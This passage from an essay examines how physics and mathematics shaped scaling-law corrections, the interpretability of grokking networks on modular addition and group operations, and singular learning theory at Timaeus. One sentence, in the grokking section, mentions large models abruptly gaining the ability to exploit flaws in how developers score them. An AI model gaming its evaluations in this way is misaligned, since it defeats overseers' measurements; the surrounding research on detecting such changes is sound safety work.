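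Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked this out from the two published papers. The 2020 count had left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The embedding grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion. The total is therefore about N + ωN^(1/3), where N is the count without the embedding and ω is a constant. Pearce and Song put this into Hoffmann's loss formula and found that for very small models the exponent becomes β/(α/3 + β), which is 3/4 when α and β are equal. Over the range of sizes in the 2020 study, simulated training runs gave 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five real models of under five million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and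 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

Kaplan and colleagues deliberately left embedding parameters out of their count, because including them blurred a trend that otherwise put networks of different depths on a single line. This choice made one law cleaner but distorted another, so Greenspan's worry that theorists over-value simplicity applies rather well here.

Another kind of mistake was the length of the warm-up, the first steps of training, when the learning rate usually rises from a tiny value. The 2020 study used 3,000 warm-up steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For small models, that was at least as long as the best possible run. These models needed extra data just to get through the warm-up, so the best model at low compute budgets seemed smaller than it was, which tilted the line again.

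Batch size, the amount of text used for each update, had a similar effect. With about half a million tokens per update, the best runs for small models had only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this problem and corrected for it with a formula from earlier work. Porian and colleagues instead searched for good settings by experiment. The optimiser, the program that applies the updates, averages over past steps. They found that with small batches they also had to change β₂, which sets how far back this average goes. Learning-rate decay lowers the loss, but it hardly affects which model size is best.

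Pearce and Song consider the counting the main cause of the gap and think other differences had minor effects, but in Porian and colleagues' step-by-step experiments it accounts for less than half of the gap. That share might differ if the corrections were made in another order. Even so, Porian and colleagues' account is probably more complete, because they used close to the original compute, about a thousand times more than Pearce and Song, and isolated the effect of the warm-up.

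### An error in the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gave an implausibly narrow interval for the exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the published figures, partly by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss, and fitted the formula again. Their interval was about 50 times wider. An interval as narrow as the original would need 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

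The cause was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the search stopped early. Hoffmann's group confirmed this. The new fit gave an exponent of 0.51, consistent with the other two methods, and about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the group had used for Chinchilla. The faulty fit had implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with more precise software and again found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times wider than the original.

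The same problem still occurs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that in 183 of 900 fits of the 2020 formula, the optimiser left two of the four constants practically at their starting values. When fitted only to runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters, the 2020 formula was also less accurate than Hoffmann's at other ratios. Part of the older formula may still be useful, though. It puts size and data inside one bracket, so the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model, while Hoffmann's formula adds separate terms for the two. *Skaling* (2026) combines this coupling with Hoffmann's exponents. On one large collection of runs, the combined formula's error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of Hoffmann's, although the two did about equally well on the most distant extrapolations.

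### What physical reasoning contributed

The 2020 study reduced a very complicated system to three quantities, compute (C), parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and the later studies kept them. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to divide C between N and D. They still assumed power laws and used the same approximation, C = 6ND, for their third method, but they found a different exponent.

Kaplan and colleagues also checked their laws against each other, as a good theorist would. Their law for compute had the loss falling as C^−0.050. But if data grows only as C^0.27, the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03 under their law for data, so for a large enough model the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and suggested that such a model might have extracted all the reliable information in text.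 In hindsight, the contradiction probably came mostly from the 0.27 exponent, which was wrong. If data grows as C^0.5, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048, which is almost the rate the compute law predicts. The check was good, but the group explained the contradiction with a deep conjecture and didn't suspect their measurement of the exponent.

Theory would have helped little with the warm-up or β₂, because people mostly learn by training models that a setting which is harmless in a large model can ruin a small one. Pearce and Song could diagnose the counting error on paper, though. The mistakes can't simply be blamed on physicists, or the corrections credited to machine learning engineers, because the 2020 group included people who built the optimised training code, and the 2022 group, which had trained some of the largest models of its time, misdiagnosed the earlier error and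 made a fitting error of its own.

If measurements are less accurate at one end of the range, the fitted line can have the wrong slope, and more data of the same kind will make that slope look more certain. This applies to any trend that researchers extrapolate, including the trends in task length covered in a later section.

### Why the power laws arise

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath their "thermodynamics". Some later theories produce the corrected exponent of one half. Porian and colleagues cite two derivations, one for a simplified form of linear regression and the other for data generated by a two-layer network. Both use toy models, so they make the exponent less mysterious but don't explain it for language models.

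*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to explain scaling laws through properties of the data. Brill describes himself as a former astrophysicist and now works at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation. His model uses percolation theory, which comes from statistical physics, as do the renormalisation methods in a later section. In percolation, points connect at random. They form many separate clusters when connections are rare, and one giant cluster dominates above a critical threshold.

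Below the threshold, the data consists of many separate subtasks, a few common and most rare. Suppose the k-th most common subtask has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and a model has room to learn the n most common. The share of cases it still gets wrong is the sum of the remaining frequencies, which is roughly proportional to n⁻ᵃ, so the loss also follows a power law. Above the threshold, the model has to approximate one connected structure. If that structure has d dimensions and the model divides it into N pieces, each piece is about N^(−1/d) wide, so the error falls as a power of N, more slowly when d is larger. Other researchers had proposed the two mechanisms separately, and Brill derives both from one model.

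This is a clearer case of transfer than the 2020 paper, since the physics is in the equations and the author's background is documented, although an astrophysicist may well have learnt percolation theory after leaving the field. Many different processes produce power laws, so deriving one is weak evidence for the theory. A more convincing test would be to measure the structure of a body of text and predict the exponent from it before training a model, and Brill claims only progress towards that for language models. His 2026 model treats each cluster as a random tree, which a hierarchy of hidden variables splits into smaller and smaller clusters. Researchers could also use data generated this way to test interpretability methods, because they know its structure in advance.

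## Reverse-engineering networks that learn modular addition and group operations

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a model computes, which isn't necessary for fitting a scaling law. They have come closest to a full explanation in small networks that learn modular addition, and that explanation is mostly school trigonometry. On harder group operations, two research teams studied the same kind of network with much the same mathematics and disagreed about how it worked.

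### Grokking

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. It makes a convenient toy model because a modulus of p gives only p² possible questions, researchers know all the answers, and they can train a network on some questions and test it on the rest.

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks like this. A network would soon answer every training question correctly while doing badly on questions it hadn't seen, which usually means that it has memorised its examples and that more training won't help. But when training went on long enough, test accuracy rose sharply. They called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

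In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) treated grokking as a small example of a worrying pattern in large models, which sometimes gain abilities abruptly, including the ability to exploit flaws in how their developers score them. It would help to have a measure that changes before such an ability appears.

### The algorithm inside a small transformer

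Their main network was a one-layer transformer. Most language models are transformers, and each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, followed by a block of ordinary neurons. This network had four heads and 512 neurons. It read a, b and an equals sign, then scored each of the 113 possible values of a + b modulo 113. The group trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it climbed to nearly 100%.

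Lieberum, one of the group, had noticed early on that quantities inside such a network rose and fell regularly as an input number increased. The standard tool for analyzing such patterns is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers can contain waves of 56 frequencies, where frequency k means k full cycles between 0 and 113. Random weights would contain a little of every frequency. The network's embedding contained significant amounts of only six, and its later parts used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

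From this, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm. For each frequency k, write w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle at angle wa, and does the same for b. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two points with the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

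The result is the point at angle w(a + b). A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so wrapping around needs no extra step. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only for the correct c.

A smaller case, 3 + 5 modulo 7, shows why several frequencies help. The right answer is 1, and the score for each candidate answer c is the sum of cos(2πk(8 − c)/7) over the chosen frequencies k.

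| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the neighbouring answer, 2, scores 0.62. Adding k = 2 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbour's to 0.40, because each step round the second circle is twice as long, which puts neighbours further apart. The answers 4 and 5 score well on the second circle but badly on the first, so their totals stay low.

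The problem is much worse modulo 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, the scores would be 5 and about 2.6. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of frequencies sufficient for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By its formula, six randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer modulo 113 scores more than a fifth lower than the right one, and nine are enough for a modulus ten times larger.

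Nanda and colleagues tested the hypothesized algorithm with ablations, which remove or replace part of a network to see what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. A simple formula in a single frequency closely fit 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing their outputs with the formula's raised the loss by only 3%. These tests are demanding because the network has to keep working with little left beyond what the hypothesis describes.

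The group also used the ablations to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the trigonometric algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about 9,400, test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the algorithm was already forming. Test accuracy jumped in the last stage, up to about 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks didn't grok.

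This is limited as a warning system because the group needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track, and couldn't predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages.

The algorithm may begin to form even earlier than these measures suggest. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted the alignment of the waves from networks that hadn't generalised and used it to build idealised networks. In one experiment with deliberately corrupted training answers, the idealised networks reached 95.8% accuracy, while the original networks scored 0.40%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an existing algorithm. But the researchers supplied the ideal shape of the waves,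 which may account for some of the accuracy.

### An effective theory of the same jump

Physicists often describe a complicated system with an effective theory, a simplified description that keeps only the few quantities relevant to the question. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, working in MIT's Department of Physics, took this approach in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). Their toy model learns ordinary addition. It gives each number a position (E₀ for 0, E₁ for 1, and so on), adds the positions of the two inputs, and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer.

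Suppose the model has learnt that 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same answer, and that the decoder never gives the same answer for two different inputs. Then E₀ + E₂ must equal E₁ + E₁. If the model has also learnt that 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 have the same answer, then E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂. These equations place E₀, E₁, E₂ and E₃ at equal distances along a line, with E₂ = 2E₁ − E₀ and E₃ = 3E₁ − 2E₀. A model that has also seen 2 + 2 = 4 will get 1 + 3 right without having seen it, because E₁ + E₃ = E₂ + E₂. Without the facts about 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, E₃ could be anywhere, and the model could get 1 + 3 right only by chance.

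Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the real loss with an effective loss, the average squared amount by which the positions violate such equations, scaled by the overall size of the positions. This loss doesn't depend on the decoder. They could then calculate how often a random training set forces the numbers onto a line. With ten numbers, this probability rises steeply when the training set contains about 40% of the possible sums, and the time real networks took to form a line also changed sharply at about 40%.

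The theory also predicts how quickly the network generalises. The slowest part of the error shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ depends on which sums are in the training set. Below the threshold, λ is usually zero, so the network never generalises. Above it, λ grows with the amount of data, so the network generalises sooner. Real networks followed this trend but didn't match the exact numbers.

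They also trained many models with different decoder learning rates and weight decays, and sorted the outcomes into four phases. In comprehension, the model generalises soon after it fits the training data, and in grokking it does so at least 1,000 steps later. In memorisation, it fits the training data but never generalises, and in confusion it can't fit the training data. On the resulting phase diagrams, grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation. They concluded that grokking is mostly a symptom of badly chosen settings. In a transformer, it vanished when they used a lot of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

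This explains things that the trigonometric algorithm doesn't, such as why a network needs a minimum amount of data, why it learns slowly just above that minimum, and how to avoid the delay. But the toy model's designers built in the step that adds the two positions, so the model can't show how a transformer learns to add. Nanda and colleagues found how it does, and showed that the change inside the network was gradual, but they had no theory of the data threshold. Among the ideas borrowed from physics, the effective loss contributed the most, since it produced the 40% figure. "Phase diagram" is largely a new name for a search over training settings, though a physicist may be more likely to map the results and ask what lies between two regions.

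Later work brings the two approaches closer together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an account of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, where a circuit is a set of connected parts that does one job. Weight decay favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights for the same result. Experiments confirmed this account's prediction that a network which has grokked should lose its ability to generalise if training continues on too little data. Physicists' tools have also stayed in use. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) claims to derive the transition from first principles, and singular learning theory has its own measure of such transitions, the learning coefficient.

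### From addition to groups

An explanation of one network may not apply to another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks very similar to Nanda's often use a different method. They also place the inputs on a circle, but they average the two points instead of rotating. The midpoint between angles wa and wb lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, so all pairs with the same sum share a line, and the network can compute the answer from it. The method fails when the two points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, and networks often compensate by using several imperfect copies of the method. Changes in width or attention strength could switch a network sharply from one method to the other. A Fourier transform of the embedding would show a few strong waves in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two methods.

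*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies a larger family of tasks, group operations, to find out how much networks have in common. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which the bracketing doesn't matter, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, called S₅, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters in S₅.

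Mathematicians often study a group by assigning a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Such an assignment is a representation, and all representations break down into a few basic ones, called irreducible. For modular addition, these are essentially rotations, one for each frequency. Someone who knows this will recognise the trigonometric algorithm as a special case and can guess the general one. With ρ(a) for the matrix of a, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network

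- turns the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b),
- multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and
- scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on its diagonal.

The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when c = ab. A 2D rotation by θ has trace 2cos θ, which is the source of the cosines in modular addition.

"A Toy Model of Universality" (Chughtai et al., 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer trained to compose permutations in the group S₅. Its theory is that these networks use representations, which map each permutation to a matrix so that composing permutations becomes multiplying matrices. If so, the network's 120 output logits, one for each possible answer, should be mixtures of a few specific patterns, one for each representation the network uses. In the main network, two such patterns accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits,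 and keeping only those two lowered the test loss by 70%. The paper also reports finding the representation matrices in the embeddings and their products in the hidden neurons. Different networks used different representations, so the paper concludes that the general algorithm is universal but the choice of representations is not.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrices are 1 and −1. They too had noticed early on that activity concentrated on particular representations. But when they plotted the total input to a single neuron, it took only a few distinct values.

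We can see why from the shuffles. Suppose a neuron helps to check whether two shuffles together move card 1 to fifth place. They do so only if the first shuffle puts card 1 in the place from which the second moves a card to fifth. Each place has its own number: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The neuron receives the number for the place in the first shuffle and the negative of the number for the place in the second. Their sum is zero if the places match, and positive or negative if they don't. The neuron outputs nothing for a negative sum, so other neurons with the signs reversed cover those cases. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of card and place, are enough to identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles that put a particular card in a particular place form a coset, hence the title.

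Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the shuffles of six cards, and more than 99% of the neurons responded at least somewhat to cosets. They then altered the networks to test predictions from their theory. Reversing the signs of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions left it at 100%. When they let the neurons respond to negative sums as strongly as to positive ones, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which the matrix theory gives no reason to expect. They also proved that the number of cosets two shuffles share correlates with the trace, so the pattern in the scores, which had looked like good evidence for matrix multiplication, would appear under either theory.

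### A test that neither explanation passed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, set a harder test. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove its accuracy with less effort than trying every input. The team built an idealised network from a proposed explanation and calculated the margin between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. They then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

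On 100 networks trained on S₅, the coset explanation never guaranteed accuracy above 0%. The matrix explanation didn't specify what the neurons do in enough detail to prove a guarantee. Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier groups had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, and the neurons use those vectors. For the shuffles of four cards, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. It also explained why networks learn one representation of S₅ far more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had been a puzzle in the earlier work. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons for a complete circuit, and the other needs at least 100.

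The proof guaranteed nothing for about half the networks, and many of those also turned out not to work the way the new explanation describes. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half the networks they trained. But a failed proof isn't strong evidence against an explanation, since the researchers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the explanation into mathematics.

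Their most useful experiment may be a simpler one, in which they repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation couldn't be true. The results pointed in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset theory, but passing them was only weak support. Stander and colleagues had warned that researchers should treat proposed mechanisms as "theories until they have been thoroughly tested", and that warning applied to their own theory.

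Both earlier groups were partly right. Wu and colleagues proved that weights that fit a single representation and are constant on cosets must have the form they found. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that each neuron in a simple two-layer network almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where the two differ). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) had analysed the simpler case in which each neuron settles on one frequency. The general proof requires neurons that square their input and training data that include every possible question, leaving no unseen questions on which the network could grok.

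McCracken and colleagues used cosets to reconcile the rival accounts of modular addition. When the modulus is 91 (7 × 13), the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 together determine the answer. A prime modulus like 113 doesn't split this way, but a wave still groups numbers that lie close together on its circle, and neurons respond to the group that contains the answer. Several of these groups, one for each frequency, have only the right answer in common. This description fits both the networks that rotate and the ones that average, but partly because it leaves out how they do the calculation.

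Everyone in this dispute needed group theory, so this is a real case of transfer from mathematics, wherever the researchers learnt it. Stander and colleagues, for example, identified their cosets by checking every neuron against all 156 subgroups of S₅.

The same knowledge probably made the matrix algorithm too easy to accept, because the algorithm is elegant, gives the right answer for any finite group, and includes the earlier result as a special case. But a proof that an algorithm works shows only that a network could use it. The evidence that Chughtai and colleagues expressed in terms of representations looked decisive until someone showed that another mechanism would produce the same evidence. Mathematicians' habit of looking for counterexamples is a good remedy if they also apply it to experiments. Wu provided such a counterexample by testing the explanation on a network where it had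 to be false, after two papers had already claimed to understand these networks.

Researchers picked modular addition and S₅ because mathematicians had already worked out their structure, so the success of group theory here is little evidence of how well it would work on tasks whose structure nobody knows. Stander and colleagues found the work difficult even though their network was very small and they could run every possible input through it.

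### Arithmetic in language models

Similar waves appear in language models, even though sums are only a small part of the ordinary text from which they learn numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises several findings. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that language models use slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and fast waves for modular arithmetic, which can determine details such as whether the answer is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix, which goes round like Nanda's circles but also rises as the numbers get larger. To add a and b, the model builds the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b.

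The complete algorithm carries over less well. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, does calculations with hours, days and months. To find the month ten months after August, a network like Nanda's would move around a circle of twelve months. Llama first adds 8 and 10 to get 18, as in ordinary addition, then converts 18 to June. It uses the same addition mechanism for all three cycles, and the researchers traced the relevant waves to just 28 neurons. They studied only these cycles in one model, and caution that others may work differently.

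A model may also contain waves that are of little use. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all language models have waves in their representations of numbers, but that only some arrange numbers so that a linear rule can separate them into classes. Which models do so depends on their training data, architecture, optimiser and tokeniser. A few strong frequencies were a good clue to how Nanda's network calculated, but finding them in a language model doesn't establish that the model calculates with them.

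*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models solve arithmetic digit by digit. *Close enough?* describes evidence for separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as a single token. It also describes a typical mistake in long sums, where the answer is off by one because noise has pushed a carry across the boundary between two digits. A network that adds modulo 113, with one token per number, never has to carry, so studying it could not have revealed this kind of mistake.

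## Singular learning theory at Timaeus

Nanda's group could follow a network's modular addition mechanism as it formed only because they already knew which five frequencies to track. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit that began in 2023, want a measure that works before anyone understands the mechanism. They take it from singular learning theory, a theory of learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Its founder, Sumio Watanabe, built it on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Timaeus uses the theory to study how structure forms in a network during training, an approach it calls developmental interpretability. Few AI safety projects rely on such advanced pure mathematics, so Timaeus is a good case for examining what the mathematics adds.

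### Why neural networks are singular

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if different parameter settings give different predictions and every small change to the parameters alters the predictions at a rate that data can detect. A straight line with a slope and an intercept is regular. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks fail both, as the earlier example of rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights shows.

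Suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right answer is always 0. The average squared error is then proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The best settings therefore form a cross, the two axes of the (w₁, w₂) plane. A regular model with two parameters might instead have the loss w₁² + w₂², whose graph is a round bowl with a single lowest point.

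The two differ in how many settings are nearly as good as the best. In the bowl, the settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the area 100-fold. For the cross, within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), and the same cut shrinks it only about six-fold. Watanabe proved that, under fairly general conditions, the volume of such settings near a best one follows

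V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity and c is a constant. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1. The centre of the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2.

Each parameter of a regular model adds ½ to λ, so 2λ works as a count of effective parameters. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds 0, and one whose effect grows only as w⁴ adds ¼. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) stress in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that steepness doesn't affect λ, so w² and 100w² both add ½. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify good parameters when the tolerated error halves.

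The loss of a real model is rarely a simple product of powers, but a theorem from algebraic geometry guarantees a change of variables that turns it into one near any point. Hironaka proved this theorem, called resolution of singularities, in 1964. The exponents in the product, together with how the change of variables stretches volume, give a candidate value of λ for each factor. λ is the smallest candidate, and m is the number of factors that tie for it. The loss w₁²w₂² needs no change of variables, and both factors give ½, so λ is ½ and m is 2. For w₁²w₂⁴ the candidates are ½ and ¼, so λ is ¼ and m is 1.

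### The free-energy formula

Watanabe's main results concern Bayesian learning, which doesn't pick one parameter setting. A Bayesian learner starts with a weight for every setting and multiplies it by the probability which that setting gives to the data. With n examples and an average loss of Lₙ(w), the multiplier is exp(−nLₙ(w)). The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight inside it, so the learner favours regions with low free energy. Physicists use a quantity of the same name to combine the energy of a state with the number of ways a system can be in it. Near a good setting w*, Watanabe's formula is

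F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. The first term measures fit and the other two measure complexity. With 10,000 examples, log n is 9.21 and log log n is 2.22.

| Loss | λ | m | λ log n | (m − 1) log log n | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| w₁²w₂² | ½ | 2 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

If both regions fit the data equally well, the formula predicts that the second will hold about 900 (e^6.8) times as much weight as the first. The bounded terms can change that factor, but a direct count gives a similar one. Settings with a loss below 1/10,000 fill 0.008% of the square in the first case and 5.6% in the second, a ratio of about 700. Both models have two parameters and can reach zero loss, so comparing their parameter counts or final losses would not reveal this preference.

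The formula also predicts that a learner can move from one solution to another as data accumulates. Suppose the bowl fits better by 0.001 per example. With 1,000 examples, its advantage in fit is 1 and its disadvantage in complexity is 5.4, so the cross holds about 99% of the weight. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 10 and the disadvantage is 6.8, so the bowl holds about 96%. The two have equal weight at around 6,600 examples. Timaeus originally bet that neural networks form many of their internal structures in transitions like this one, from a simpler solution to a more complex and accurate one.

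### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. Lau and colleagues therefore defined a local learning coefficient, which describes only the neighbourhood of the trained parameters w*, and estimated it as

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of nearby settings − loss at w*)

with β = 1/log n. They draw the nearby settings with a probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), where γ sets how strongly the draws stay close to w*. The usual program for this is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts at w* and takes many small steps, each of which combines a push downhill on a batch of data, a pull back towards w* and some random noise. In a narrow valley the noise keeps raising the loss, but where many directions are flat the program can wander at little cost.

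A physicist would recognise why this works for a bowl. A particle shaken by heat in a bowl has, on average, half a unit of thermal energy for each direction, however steep the sides, and each direction also adds ½ to λ. With 10,000 examples, nβ is 1,086, so the average loss in the two-parameter bowl should rise by about 0.0009, which gives an estimate of 1 for λ.

The best test uses deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues estimated these coefficients accurately for networks of up to 100 million parameters, even when the parameters came from ordinary training. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy, although most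 runs had reached a training loss of about zero. The true coefficient for ResNet18 is unknown, so only comparisons between runs mean much.

The sampler can fail in several ways. Hoogland and colleagues show that large steps can make the estimate explode, while with small steps it never settles. If the pull towards w* is too weak, the program moves to a better solution nearby, which can make the estimate negative. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), carefully calibrated settings gave a coefficient of 116.7 ± 2.2 for one small network, but settings carried over from another network gave an estimate of 157 ± 57. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable. Even on deep linear networks, *From Global to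 Local* (2025) found that the standard sampler gave estimates that were too low and more variable at what it calls special parameters.

### Stages in the training of small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers and estimated the coefficient throughout. One was a language model of about three million parameters, with two layers of attention heads and no blocks of ordinary neurons. It learned from part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and had to work out a hidden linear rule from the examples in its prompt. The group smoothed each curve of estimates, put a boundary wherever it levelled off, and then looked for changes inside the model that matched. For the language model they found these:

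| Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of several tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads that find an earlier use of the current token and attend to what came next |

The last two kinds of head form an induction circuit, which helps a model continue repeated text. For instance, once the name Dursley has appeared in a passage, the model gets better at completing it the next time. The group found no significant change in a fifth stage, after step 17,000.

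The smaller model first learned to guess without using the examples in its prompt, then learned to use them. Later, its coefficient fell sharply while many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, shrank to zero. During this period, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Safety researchers would want to catch a change like this, and an ordinary test score would not have shown it.

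The group trained each model from five random starts and found much the same stages each time. All five language models went through the first four stages, though in three of them the late period split further. All five regression models went through the same five stages. As a further control, the group measured the curvature of the regression model's loss using the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, which are standard summaries of how sharply the loss bends, revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages.

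But the group looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, and so much changes during training that some matches were likely wherever the boundaries fell. The boundaries also depend on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau. More fundamentally, the theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained model hasn't reached. Hoogland and colleagues found stable estimates when they held the sampler close enough to the trained weights, but called it surprising that the method works far from a minimum. They also couldn't fully explain why the coefficient sometimes fell, since the transitions they took from the theory, like the switch from cross to bowl, raise it.

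In principle, a researcher could compute the coefficient for any model and look more closely wherever it changes, but they would still have to find out what changed in the model. Even for such a small language model, estimating the coefficient for one training run's checkpoints took about 200 hours on a single GPU.

### One attention head at a time

A single coefficient for a whole network can't show where a change happened. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated a coefficient for one attention head by letting the sampler vary only that head's weights. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of text to see how tightly that text constrains the head.

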